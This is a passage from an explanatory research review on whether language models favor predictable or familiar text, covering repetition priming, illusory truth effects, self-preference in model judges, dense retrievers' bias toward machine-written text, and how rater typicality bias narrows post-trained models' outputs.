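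A weak correlation could still come from a model using its own probabilities to answer. If so, model A's answers should match A's probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model B. Song and colleagues tested this on a set of models that included near-twins, such as copies of one model trained from different random starting points. After accounting for how similar two models were, they found that a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than the other model's. A second experiment, in which models chose the better next word for a passage, gave the same result, even when the passages were nonsense or random words and had no correct answer.

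A model can prefer easy text without reporting its probabilities, as long as they influence its judgments. But ease should influence a model's answer to a question like "Which sentence is better English?", and it had at most a small effect. Even the small correlation may have another cause, because the features that make a sentence acceptable also tend to make it probable under any well-trained model. The lack of a strong effect fits Żatuchin's finding that models chose their own product listings hardly more often than other models' listings.

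Other researchers have reported more self-knowledge after special training. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict facts about their own answers, such as the second character. A model predicted its own behavior better than a second model trained on the same facts about the first. The models had no such advantage on many longer answers or in predicting whether a hint would sway them. Betley and colleagues (2025) reported that models trained to write insecure code could describe their code as insecure. Song and colleagues reply that Binder's comparison didn't control for how similar the models were, and that Betley's models may have learned from ordinary text which descriptions go with such code.

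Neither positive result concerns the predictability of text that someone else wrote, which a model would need to notice when comparing two listings. The models Song tested all date from 2024 or earlier, though, and the researchers acknowledge that larger, closed models might do better. The failure to anticipate the effect of hints also suggests that a model's own account of whether a text's style swayed it is unreliable.

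### What repeating a word does to a model

Repetition allows a more direct test because the experimenter controls it. Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, ran matched experiments on people and on 15 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Seven were base models and eight were post-trained.

In the first task, the model classified 182 nouns, such as "tiger" and "bus", as living or nonliving. Each noun came up four times, with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other words between appearances. The researchers measured how strongly the model favored the correct answer, and then how much this changed from the first appearance to a later one, i:

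margin = log P(correct) − log P(incorrect)

priming_i = margin_i − margin_1

A positive priming score means repetition helped. If the logarithms are natural, a score of 5 means the odds of the correct answer rose about 150-fold.

In the second task, the model filled a blank in a sentence, such as "James had to see his doctor about his ___". The researchers chose sentences in which people rarely give the target word, here "rash", so that any increase in its probability would come mostly from the word's earlier appearance. They measured priming as the change in the target word's log probability.

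| Model | Classification, base | Classification, post-trained | Blanks, base | Blanks, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +5.18 | +3.78 | +2.11 | +1.78 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | +5.59 | +3.31 | +2.42 | +1.32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +5.52 | +2.31 | +2.78 | +1.14 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | +5.32 | −4.14 | +2.95 | +0.61 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +5.04 | +3.21 | +3.71 | +1.85 |
| Llama 3 8B | +6.89 | +2.05 | +4.12 | +1.02 |
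| Mistral 7B | +5.34 | −1.63 | +3.24 | +1.41 |
| Phi-4 14B | not tested | +3.80 | not tested | +1.62 |

The figures give the priming at the fourth appearance. Repetition helped every base model in both tasks, and it helped just as much after 15 intervening words as after one. It helped the post-trained models less, and for most of them the benefit faded as more words intervened. In the classification task, repetition hurt two of them on average. Among the post-trained Qwen models, the benefit was smaller in larger models, but Phi-4 is as large as the biggest Qwen and showed no reversal, so size can't fully explain the pattern.

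People fell in between. Forty people classified ten of the nouns, and their average response time fell from 648 milliseconds at the first appearance to 539 at the fourth, while their accuracy rose from 92.3% to 97.1%. The gain in speed faded as more words intervened, as it did in most post-trained models, but repetition never made people slower. In the sentence task, 38 other people produced the target word 11.2% of the time without having seen it and 41.7% after three exposures. Only the patterns in people and models can be compared, because milliseconds and log probabilities have no common scale.

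Ren and Wang conclude that base models process repeated words automatically, while post-trained models re-evaluate them in context. Their results support a less psychological explanation for much of the effect. The earlier answers stayed in the prompt, so a model given "tiger" again could copy the answer "living" from beside the earlier "tiger". When the researchers replaced those answers with dots, priming in the base models fell to about 15% of its former size, an average of +0.70. Most of the benefit therefore came from the recorded answer, not from the word becoming easier. In the post-trained models, priming without the answers averaged −2.36.

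Some of the effect seems to come from the word itself. The researchers swapped the meanings of the answer labels so that copying an old answer would be wrong, and still found a significant benefit from repetition in three of the seven base models.

Ren and Wang also looked for the parts of the network responsible for priming. Attention heads are components that let a model draw on information from earlier in the text. They switched off the ten heads whose attention to earlier appearances of a word best predicted priming. In the Llama base model, priming fell from 6.89 to 2.62, compared with 6.12 when they switched off ten random heads. In the post-trained Llama model, it barely changed, from 2.05 to 1.97. This is good causal evidence about how base models use a word's earlier appearances. It is less clear why priming is weaker after post-training, and Ren and Wang allow that post-training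 may simply teach models to avoid repetition.

### More repetition is not always more predictable

Even in base models, the effect of repetition depends on where one measures it. In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) gave 13 models up to 30 copies of a word in a row. Wang measured the probability of the same word coming next in three of the models, and it rose before leveling off by about 20 copies. When the copies were followed by a new sentence with a blank, the word's probability in the blank typically rose at first and then fell. For the base version of Qwen2.5 14B, it averaged 0.223 after 3 copies and 0.065 after 30. The decline was weakest in one small model, whose average was still rising at 30 copies, although many individual words had already passed their peak.

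Thirty copies of an unrelated word did not produce the effect, so the effect isn't a general response to long or repetitive prompts. Filling the space with words related to the target made the target's synonyms more likely but barely changed the likelihood of the target itself.

The curve is only superficially similar to the inverted U that Montoya and colleagues found for people's liking. In Wang's models, the predictability itself falls, and the experiment doesn't involve liking. People's liking may fall because of boredom, but Wang doesn't propose that the models get tired.

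Ren and Wang tested whether repetition made a correct answer more likely, and Wang tested whether it made a word more likely. Neither study measures a preference, because a model could show both effects without rating a repeated product any higher.

### Do models believe what they have seen before?

Experiments on the illusory truth effect come closer to testing a judgment of value, because the model has to rate the repeated material. Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, ran the same experiment on 1,000 people and 1,000 participants simulated with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that is no longer available. They wrote 100 statements, such as "The Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches". Each participant rated 32 statements for truth, interest, importance or sentiment (how sad or cheerful the statement was), and then rated another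 32, half of them repeated from the first set.

The model had no memory between one prompt and the next, so the second prompt began with a list of the earlier statements and the ratings it had given them. The researchers then compared a statement's average rating without earlier exposure, r, with its average after exposure, r′:

r′ = r + offset + tilt × (r − 3.5)

The offset is the predicted rise in rating for a statement that participants would otherwise rate as neutral, which is 3.5 on the six-point scale. The tilt is how much the rise depends on the original rating. For truth ratings, the offset was 0.26 in people and 0.54 in the model. The tilt was negative in both, so repetition raised ratings less for statements that already seemed true. Exposure did not reliably raise ratings of interest, importance or sentiment in either people or the model.

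The match is impressive, and it also holds for participants who had already rated a statement's truth. Seeing the statement again made no difference to their second truth rating. But the model's earlier rating was still in its context, so it could simply repeat it, whereas people had to remember theirs. Some of the model's truth ratings were also odd. It gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" the highest possible rating, 6.0, while people gave it 2.0.

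Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, tried to reproduce the effect in four newer models. Each model played a social media user who saw five feeds of four posts and could comment on, reshare or ignore each post. One statement appeared in every feed, and the other 15 posts appeared once. The model then used a seven-point scale to rate the repeated statement and three new ones. The researchers used Griffin's 100 statements and collected 336,000 ratings.

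If repetition specifically affects belief, only the truth ratings should rise, but if it works more like mere exposure, the other ratings should too. The table gives the average difference between repeated and new statements.

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
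| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma shows a genuine illusory truth effect, because its truth ratings rose most. They class Qwen's result as a mere-exposure effect, since its ratings rose on every scale, and most for importance. GPT-5-nano showed no reliable change in its truth ratings and rated repeated statements slightly less interesting. Llama's truth ratings rose slightly, while its ratings on every other scale fell.

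The case for Gemma is weaker than that label suggests. Repetition had a large effect on its truth ratings, but its ratings for importance and sentiment also rose substantially. Those two ratings did not rise substantially among Griffin's human participants. When Bouleimen and colleagues fitted Griffin's equation to their data, the offset for Gemma at the higher of two randomness settings was 0.87 for truth and 0.88 for importance. Repetition therefore raised truth and importance ratings by about the same amount for a claim that the model would otherwise rate as neutral.

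These rises may also have causes other than processing ease. A reader who sees a statement in every feed could reasonably conclude that it is important because many people seem to be posting it, even if the text is no easier to process. The model's own comments also stayed in the context, so if it had reshared the claim with approval, a high rating would be consistent with what it had already written. In Begg's experiment, people believed statements from a known liar, apparently because they had forgotten who said them. A model with the whole exchange in its context can draw on the earlier text directly, so it does not need to rely on a vague sense of familiarity.

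Differences between individual simulations, each with its own set of other posts, accounted for about 25% of the variation in ratings, and differences between statements accounted for 24%. Repetition, the choice of model and the type of rating together explained only 6.4%. The average effects are precise because there are so many ratings, but they are little help in predicting how a model will rate a particular claim. The models were also small, so the results may not hold for the most capable ones.

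### Which parts of the human mechanism models have

Some text is more predictable to a language model than other text. These differences correspond reasonably well to what people find easy, and repetition changes them. But they are differences in probability, not effort, so any theory in which ease matters because it saves work or speeds up recognition has no direct counterpart in a transformer.

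It is much less certain whether a model keeps a usable record of predictability. Ren and Wang's attention heads carry information about an earlier word forward to a later answer, but that information is about the word itself, not how predictable it was. A person can recognize a phrase as familiar without recalling where it came from, but no experiment here shows a model doing something similar. Song's results also count against the idea that models use their own probabilities when they judge sentences.

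The models show no sign of a common rule that turns ease into a favorable judgment. Griffin's model followed the human pattern, but the four later models each responded to repetition differently. This doesn't prove that they lack such a rule, since Unkelbach's participants also learned opposite rules from different training. But it does mean that nobody can predict how a given model will respond to repeated text from the way people respond.

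Researchers could combine existing methods to test directly whether predictability raises a model's truth ratings. In Gemma and Qwen, whose weights are public, they could measure the surprisal of each repeated claim and then switch off the attention heads that locate its earlier appearances. If the claim became less predictable but its truth ratings stayed high, predictability could not explain them.

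## Model judges and search systems that favor predictable text

Judge models often rate their own answers more highly than people do, a tendency researchers call self-preference. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that a judge rates its own answers highly because they are predictable to it, and that it rates other models' answers just as highly when they are equally predictable. The paper first appeared in 2024, and most of its judges were models from 2023.

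### Judges and people at the same perplexity difference

The data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two models' answers to a question and vote for the better one. Eight models judged the same pairs in both orders. For each judge, Wataoka's team measured self-preference as a difference between two probabilities:

bias = P(judge agrees with people | people preferred the judge's answer) − P(judge agrees with people | people preferred the other answer)

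GPT-4 had the largest bias. It agreed with people in 94% of the pairs where they preferred its answer, but in only 42% of the pairs where they preferred the other answer, which gives a bias of 0.52. This figure is probably too high. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of its pairs, so most of its opponents were weaker, and some of the votes against it may have been careless ones that a fair judge would also disagree with.

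To test their explanation, the researchers calculated each answer's perplexity under the judge, given the question, and sorted the pairs by the difference between the two answers. At each level of difference, they compared how often the judge chose the first answer with how often people did. Four of the six judges in this test leaned toward the predictable answer more strongly than people did, which wouldn't be expected if predictable answers were simply better. Several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models did the same when judging the same answers.

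The researchers then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that did not. At the same perplexity difference, four of the six judges chose their own answers about as often as they chose other models' answers. Each judge's own answers were also more predictable to it on average. Wataoka and colleagues concluded that judges favor their own answers because they favor predictable text.

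One of their judges, oasst-pythia-12b, doesn't fit this account well. It favored predictable answers more than people did, and its own answers were more predictable to it than others were, yet its measured self-preference was slightly negative. The researchers left GPT-4, which had by far the largest bias, out of the perplexity test because they could not obtain its probabilities. Their example suggests that GPT-4 was responding to style. When a user asked for a list of blue items, GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see physical objects, while GPT-3.5 just gave a list. GPT-4 preferred its own answer, although people preferred the plain list.

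The comparison with people controls for answer quality as voters see it, but not for other traits that may accompany predictability, such as a familiar layout or a cautious tone, because the researchers never varied predictability themselves.

### Wrong answers and difficult questions

Later studies used stricter controls for quality. A judge that can't solve a problem may also be unable to tell which answer to it is right, and may then choose its own wrong answer by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The competing answer stayed the same:

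effect = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

In reproductions of four earlier experiments, this kind of uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. On open-ended questions, where a panel of other models decided which answer was worse, Qwen2.5 7B gave its own worse answers an average probability of 37.6%, which was 4.9 percentage points more than it gave other models' worse answers. For Gemma 2 9B, the gap was 22.9 points.

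There is therefore less self-preference to explain than the earlier figures suggest. But the control may hide the effect of predictability. If a judge finds most models' text predictable, the replacement answer will benefit as much as the judge's own, and the subtraction will cancel the benefit. The method isolates the preference specific to a judge's own text, which was also small in Żatuchin's grids.

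Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, controlled for quality with requirements that a computer program can check. In their coding test, LiveCodeBench, each requirement was that a program pass a particular unit test. Twelve models wrote answers and judged whether all the answers met the requirements. The researchers looked only at failed requirements and calculated how often a judge wrongly passed them:

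ratio = rate of wrong passes for the judge's own answers / average rate for unrelated models' answers

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. For the nine judges with public weights, the researchers also sorted all the answers into four equal groups by perplexity under the judge. If predictability fully explained self-preference, the ratio should be close to 1 within each group. In the most predictable group, it was 1.48 for LiveCodeBench and 1.03 for HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. The other groups contained too few of the judges' own answers to be informative.

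The coding result is good evidence that something besides predictability matters, but the groups are broad. A judge's own answers may cluster at the most predictable end of a group, and the comparison would then not fully control for predictability. The medical result is close to what Wataoka's account predicts, but its control for quality is weaker because no program can check most medical requirements. The researchers instead used a majority vote of five judge models, which probably hides some of the bias that these judges share.

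Pombal and colleagues also asked the judges whether they had written each answer. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for the judges' own answers that they recognized and 0.72 for those they did not. This supports recognition over predictability as the explanation, although a judge may recognize an answer because it is predictable. The judge with by far the highest ratio on this test, GPT-5 (20.15), was again one whose perplexity the researchers could not calculate.

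### Answers in different languages

In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) controlled for correctness differently. They took multiple-choice questions that professionals had translated into 14 languages and asked judges to choose between a correct answer in one language and an incorrect answer in another. They told the judges to ignore language, but most tended to favor English answers, at least when the question was in English.

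Text in some languages is much more predictable to models than text in others, so a preference for low perplexity might explain this bias. To keep unfamiliar phrasing from raising a correct answer's perplexity, the researchers first had the judge answer the question in its own words. GPT-4.1 then rewrote both candidate answers in that style, and the researchers calculated perplexity only over the words that stated the answer.

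M-Prometheus-14B, a multilingual judge model, compared English and Chinese answers. The correlation between its preference and the difference in log perplexity was around −0.3 to −0.4. Zhou's team calls this correlation slight. It would account for about 9% to 16% of the variation in preferences, but it is at least as strong as the average correlation between exposure and liking in people.

The correlation between low perplexity and higher ratings may not reflect a preference for predictable text, because perplexity on factual answers partly measures what the model has learned. A model that has learned the capital of France will assign the right answer a high probability after the question, and will also rate that answer higher because it is right. Controlling for correctness does not remove this problem, because models have learned the answers to some questions better than others.

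At the same perplexity difference, the judge was more inclined to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one. To measure such effects, Zhou and colleagues compared two equations:

preference = α_0 + α_1 × Δppl

preference = β_0 + β_1 × Δppl + γ_language

Here Δppl is the difference in log perplexity, and γ_language is a separate shift for each language. Adding the language term improved the fit most for languages with little training text, such as Yoruba, and much less for Chinese. The researchers acknowledge that errors in rewriting the answers may have made perplexity look less important than it is. Perplexity is also hard to compare across languages, because a token can carry much more meaning in one language than in another. The result makes it unlikely that perplexity is the whole explanation, but it doesn't measure precisely how much perplexity explains.

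### Model families and token likelihood

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether model judges favor answers from their own model family, such as Llama or Qwen. The judges came from four open families released in 2024. Each family judged every pairing of the four families' answers to 194 prompts, in both orders, for 9,312 judgments in total.

Qwen wrote the strongest answers, so even an unbiased Qwen judge would choose Qwen often. The researchers therefore compared different judges' support for the same family's answers:

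lift(f) = P(f, f) − average of P(j, f) over the other three judges j

Each judge's average support for a model family was measured on a scale from 0 to 1. All four families had a positive lift, or bias toward their own family, with an average of 6.7 percentage points. The simpler method, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families, had made Qwen look very biased (16 points) and Yi unbiased. With the better method, both had a lift of 7.6 points.

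The judges assigned much higher probability to answers from their own family. The average log probability per token was −0.69 for these answers and −1.38 for other families' answers, or perplexities of about 2 and 4. The researchers then fitted a regression that controlled for answer quality (estimated from how often each family won), length, similarity of style, and the identities of the judge and the candidate. With these controls, belonging to the judge's family raised the odds of support by about 35%. When they added the judge's token likelihoods, the increase fell to about 12%. The regression coefficient dropped by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, and remained statistically significant.

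Human ratings provided another check on quality. Two annotators agreed on the better answer, or on a tie, in 266 of 400 pairs. The researchers could match 248 of these to the judges' decisions. Adding the human verdict for those pairs barely changed the family coefficient, which went from 0.370 to 0.382. So the judges weren't favoring their own families merely because people also found those answers better. However, the researchers didn't report a model that included both human verdicts and likelihood.

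Awuni and colleagues describe the 61% drop as a statistical association, not as the share that predictability causes. Models in one family learn from similar data, which could make their answers both predictable to a related judge and closer to the kind of answer it rates highly. In this kind of regression, adding a variable can also change the coefficients even if that variable isn't a cause. But measurement error could have made the drop smaller. The researchers calculated likelihood from only the first 400 characters of each answer, so part of the remaining 0.116 could still come from predictability they did not measure.

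This is the best evidence so far that predictability contributes to judges' preferences. But it concerns choices between two machine-written answers, as do the studies by Wataoka, Pombal and Roytburg. A judge could use predictability to choose between a Llama answer and a Qwen answer without generally preferring machine text to human text.

### How a search system scores documents

Research on search systems does compare human text with machine text. Many of these systems use a dense retriever, a language model that turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding. The retriever scores a document by multiplying its numbers by the corresponding numbers for the query and adding the results:

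score(q, d) = q_1 × d_1 + q_2 × d_2 + … + q_N × d_N

If each text were represented by only two numbers, a document at (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.96 for a query at (0.6, 0.8), and a document at (1, 0) would score 0.6, so the first would rank higher. Unlike a judge that compares two answers, the retriever scores each document separately and produces no written evaluation of either.

Developers often build retrievers from a model such as BERT, which has learned to fill in words hidden from a passage. They train it on queries paired with relevant passages so that it gives relevant pairs higher scores. In 2024 Sunhao Dai and colleagues reported that such retrievers ranked machine rewrites of documents above the human originals, even though the meaning was similar.

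### The argument from shared training

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Perplexity-Trap* that these retrievers favor machine text because it has low perplexity. They first had Llama 2 rewrite documents at different temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. Lower temperatures produced more predictable text, which the retriever ANCE scored higher. The correlation between perplexity and score was stronger than −0.8 in all three collections they tested.

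Of these studies, this one comes closest to changing predictability while keeping the content the same, and human annotators found few differences in quality between temperatures. But the correlations use the average for each temperature, so they are weak evidence about individual documents. More randomness may also introduce odd words that make a passage a slightly worse answer to the query.

To explain the effect, Wang and colleagues compare what the model learns in its two stages of training. Let L_1 be its average error in predicting a document's words, and let L_2 be the negative of the document's retrieval score, so that training reduces both. A gradient describes how each error responds to small changes in the document's embedding, e. Under certain assumptions, they prove that the two gradients are related:

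∂L_2/∂e = K ⊙ ∂L_1/∂e

The symbol ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication, and every entry of K is positive, so a small change to any part of the embedding that makes the words more predictable also raises the retrieval score. If a machine rewrite is more predictable throughout, it should outrank the original.

The proof makes three main assumptions: the embeddings of a query and a relevant document point in the same direction, the part of the model that turns embeddings back into words has a particular mathematical form, and retrieval training leaves that part still matched to the rest of the model. The proof also simplifies the usual calculation of word probabilities and treats a rewrite as a small change. It shows how a preference for predictable text could arise from shared training, but real retrievers may not meet these conditions.

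### The causal test and the correction

Wang's team also tried to estimate the effect of perplexity in real retrievers. Comparing predictable documents with unpredictable ones would be misleading, because the subject of a document affects both its perplexity and its relevance. They used a method from economics called instrumental variables, which relies only on the differences in perplexity that come from whether a human or a machine wrote the text:

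perplexity = β_1 × source + remainder

score = β_2 × predicted perplexity + remainder

The source is 1 for a machine rewrite and 0 for a human original, and β_2 is the estimated effect of perplexity. The researchers ran this test with six retrievers on each of three collections. Ten of the 18 estimates were significantly negative, so lower perplexity went with higher scores in those cases, and none was significantly positive.

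The method assumes that rewriting affects a document's score only through perplexity, but rewriting may also change sentence length, vocabulary and clarity. With just two sources, the estimate, β_2, is essentially the difference in average score divided by the difference in average perplexity. If rewrites score 2 points higher and have a perplexity 4 points lower, β_2 is −0.5. The same calculation with sentence length in place of perplexity would produce an apparent causal effect of sentence length. The test therefore can't separate the effect of perplexity from the effect of anything else that distinguishes the rewrites.

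The researchers then used β_2 to adjust rankings at search time, without retraining the retriever:

corrected score = score − β_2 × perplexity

Because β_2 is usually negative, the correction raises the scores of less predictable documents. Estimating β_2 takes only 128 example documents and their rewrites, and a search company could calculate each document's perplexity in advance. The table gives some of the results, with ranking quality measured by NDCG, which is higher when relevant documents appear near the top. Negative bias means that machine rewrites rank higher than human originals.

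| Retriever and collection | Quality before | Quality after | Bias before | Bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAS-B, general web | 74.97 | 75.63 | −49.17 | −9.97 |
| ANCE, general web | 69.41 | 67.73 | −21.03 | +34.95 |
| BERT, COVID research | 53.72 | 45.88 | −39.58 | −18.40 |
| RoBERTa, scientific papers | 8.85 | 8.24 | −30.90 | +32.13 |
| Contriever, scientific papers | 15.45 | 15.09 | −6.96 | +1.63 |

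The correction moved rankings toward human text in all 18 combinations of retriever and collection, usually with little loss of quality. In ten of them, it created a preference for human text. Its success isn't strong evidence that perplexity was the cause, because an adjustment based on any feature that separates machine text from human text would also move the rankings.

### Training data can reverse the preference

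Xion and Nejdl (2026) noticed in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* that nearly all the retrievers in earlier studies had been trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries and passages. The bias toward LLM-generated text might therefore come from that training and not from retrievers in general. They tested four retrievers before any training on labeled query-passage pairs, and again after training on different data.

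The test collections were SciFact (scientific abstracts) and NQ320K (passages that answer general questions), each with human originals and Llama 2 rewrites. The figures below are for the top-ranked result. They give the difference between the human and machine scores as a percentage of their average, so they can range from −200 to +200, and positive numbers favor human text.

| Retriever and test collection | Before | After MS MARCO | After human text from the test collection | After machine rewrites of that text |
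|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, SciFact | +19.9 | −25.5 | −16.5 | −57.1 |
| Contriever, NQ320K | +17.7 | −22.6 | +96.4 | −49.7 |
| E5, SciFact | −117.2 | −37.7 | −10.0 | −16.7 |
| E5, NQ320K | +51.0 | −17.2 | +43.7 | −5.7 |
| AugTriever TQGen+, SciFact | −11.3 | −75.9 | +17.1 | −24.5 |
| AugTriever TQGen+, NQ320K | −95.6 | +7.4 | +46.4 | +16.1 |
| AugTriever All, SciFact | +8.4 | −71.4 | −10.2 | −54.8 |
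| AugTriever All, NQ320K | −91.3 | −5.3 | +32.6 | −3.6 |

Before this training, the retrievers had no consistent preference. Contriever favored human text in both collections, while E5 strongly favored machine text in one and human text in the other. After training on MS MARCO, seven of the eight results favored machine text. Three of the eight had started with a stronger machine preference and moved toward human text, although Xion and Nejdl describe the change as a consistent shift toward machine text. Some of these figures are based on small counts. After MS MARCO training, AugTriever TQGen+ ranked the right human passage first for about 9 of SciFact's 300 queries and the right machine passage first for about 20.

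The cleanest comparison is between the last two columns, because the training queries and the meaning of the passages were the same and only the wording differed. In all eight cases, the result was more favorable to machine text after training on machine text than after training on human text. For Contriever on NQ320K, it went from +96.4 to −49.7. The test passages didn't change, and neither did their perplexity under any outside model, so low perplexity alone can't determine which text a retriever will rank higher.

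Retrievers trained on MS MARCO usually came to prefer machine text, even though the collection predates modern AI writing tools. A retriever may therefore not simply prefer the kind of text it learned from. Xion and Nejdl do not determine why some human-written collections have this effect and others do not.

They also tested whether each retriever gives higher scores to text that it can predict more easily. They reattached BERT's word-predicting part to each trained retriever and counted how often the more predictable of two matching passages also got the higher retrieval score. Agreement was near the 50% expected by chance, and for Contriever on SciFact it was only 42.2%.

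This measurement may be poor, because the reattached part had learned to work with the original BERT, not the retrained one. But that objection also weakens Wang's theoretical argument, which depends on the two parts still matching after retrieval training. If they still match, predictability should have agreed with the scores much more often.

### A judge that did not favor rewritten passages

Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, tested whether a model judge, rather than a retriever, prefers machine text. They sampled 4,000 query-passage pairs from MS MARCO, 1,000 at each of four levels of relevance as rated by people. Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote the passages, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, rated the relevance of both versions.

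The rewrites did not get higher ratings, and slightly more of them fell into the lower categories. Balog and colleagues then took rankings that were ideal according to the human ratings and had Gemini score them with either the original or the rewritten passages. For the 2019 queries, the rankings scored 0.883 with the original passages and 0.868 with the rewrites. For the 2020 queries, they scored 0.818 with the originals and 0.825 with the rewrites. Neither difference was significant. This is a useful counterexample because the judge and the writer came from the same model family, which should have made the rewrites more predictable to the judge. However, the researchers didn't measure perplexity, so we don't know how much more predictable the rewrites were.

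The task may explain the result, because a judge given a clear question about content has less need to rely on style. Gemini rated passages one at a time on whether they answered a query, whereas Laurito's models chose between two descriptions. Pombal's team likewise found that self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two answers directly than when they checked answers against separate requirements.

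The same Gemini judge did favor rankings produced by other language models. For the 2019 queries, the ideal ranking scored 0.892 under human ratings, and a ranking by Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.747. Under Gemini 1.5 Pro's ratings, the ideal ranking scored 0.864 and the Flash ranking scored 0.947. Both rankings used the original MS MARCO passages, so machine-written prose could not have caused this reversal. The two models apparently judged relevance similarly.

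### Cause, partial cause or marker

For retrievers, predictability seems to be more a marker of style than a cause of the preference. A retriever can learn that relevant passages tend to have a certain vocabulary or sentence structure, which machine rewrites may happen to share, without measuring how predictable the text is. This would explain why new training data can reverse the preference. Retrievers could also learn to use predictability itself as a cue, as Unkelbach's participants learned to treat ease as a sign of falsehood. That could explain the reversal too, but retrieval scores should then consistently rise or fall with the retriever's own measure of predictability. The agreement rates near 50% give little sign of this.

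Predictability is more plausible as a partial cause for judges, mainly because of the September 2026 results. But Song's team found that a model's judgments about sentences matched its own probabilities no better than those of a similar model. If the same is true of judges, likelihood may be a proxy for features that many models learn to value. Awuni's team recorded each judge's likelihoods for the same answers, so they could test this without collecting new judgments. If Yi's likelihoods predicted Qwen's choices as well as Qwen's own did, the cause would probably not be how easy the text is for the individual judge.

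A stronger test would change how predictable a text is to a judge without changing the text. Researchers could train each copy of one judge to predict writing in a different style, with no ratings or examples of good answers, then have all the copies judge the same pairs. If each copy began to favor the style it had learned to predict better, predictability would be a cause. The pairs would need to include human writing, because a preference among machine-written answers can't explain why Laurito's models chose machine-written product listings over human ones.

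## Human raters' taste for familiar text and its passage into models

Models could have learned from people to prefer predictable text. During post-training, human raters compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers that raters would prefer. If raters like familiar wording, as the research on ease of processing suggests, this training rewards familiar wording along with accuracy and usefulness.

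In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that human raters prefer familiar text and that models learn this preference from their ratings. They call the raters' tendency typicality bias, and cite Zajonc's work on exposure and Reber's on fluency. They wanted to explain mode collapse, in which a post-trained model keeps giving nearly the same answer. In their example, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee tells the same one each time.

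### How biased ratings narrow a model's writing

Developers often turn ratings into a reward, a number that predicts how much raters would like answer y to prompt x. Zhang and colleagues divide it into parts:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log p_base(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is how good the answer really is, and p_base is the probability the base model assigns to it, used as a proxy for familiarity. The weight α measures how much familiarity sways the raters, and ε is noise that depends only on the prompt.

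Training looks for new probabilities, p, that earn a high reward without moving too far from the base model:

maximize: average r(x, y) − β × KL(p ‖ p_base)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p has moved, and β sets the penalty for moving. At the best p, shifting a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing. This requires r(x, y) − β log[p(y | x) / p_base(y | x)] to be the same for every answer. Solving for p gives:

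p(y | x) ∝ p_base(y | x) × exp[r(x, y) / β]

The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side still needs scaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. The last step is to substitute the biased reward. The noise is the same for every answer, so it disappears in the scaling, and exp[(α/β) log p_base] equals p_base raised to the power α/β:

p(y | x) ∝ p_base(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp[r_true(x, y) / β]

If α is positive, the exponent is greater than 1, and likely answers gain at the expense of unlikely ones.

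Suppose that a base model tells three equally good jokes with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and that α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. The exponent is then 3. The cubes are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing each by their sum gives 78%, 17% and 5%. Unbiased raters would have left the probabilities unchanged. A better joke can still become the most likely one. If the rarest joke were better by one unit of reward, its probability would rise to 74%, compared with 93% under unbiased raters.

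### How strong the raters' preference is

To estimate α, Zhang's team used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings and tested whether the answer that was more probable under a base model got the higher helpfulness rating. *Verbalized Sampling* gives α as 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. An answer's chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating rose by 17 to 19 percentage points as the difference in log probability between it and the other answer went from one standard deviation below average to one above.

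This association is substantial, but equally correct answers can still differ in quality, and a clearer or more complete answer may be both more helpful and more probable. A very large model's probabilities may also be a poor measure of what raters find familiar, since Oh and Schuler found that larger models predict human reading times less well.

The estimates of α also can't be put directly into the exponent, because the researchers fitted α to the average log probability per token, while the derivation uses the total for the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.0057 on the total. With β = 0.1, the exponent would be only 1.057, which is about the same as lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.95. A smaller β would make the effect larger. The estimates are therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

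The same researchers found that five base models gave the higher probability to the answer raters preferred in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs across four datasets. The rates were lowest for a set of summaries compared by people (51.6% to 56.4%) and higher for UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 rated (57.5% to 60.2%). GPT-4 may have already learned the human taste for familiar text. But the check didn't control for quality, so better answers may simply tend to be more probable.

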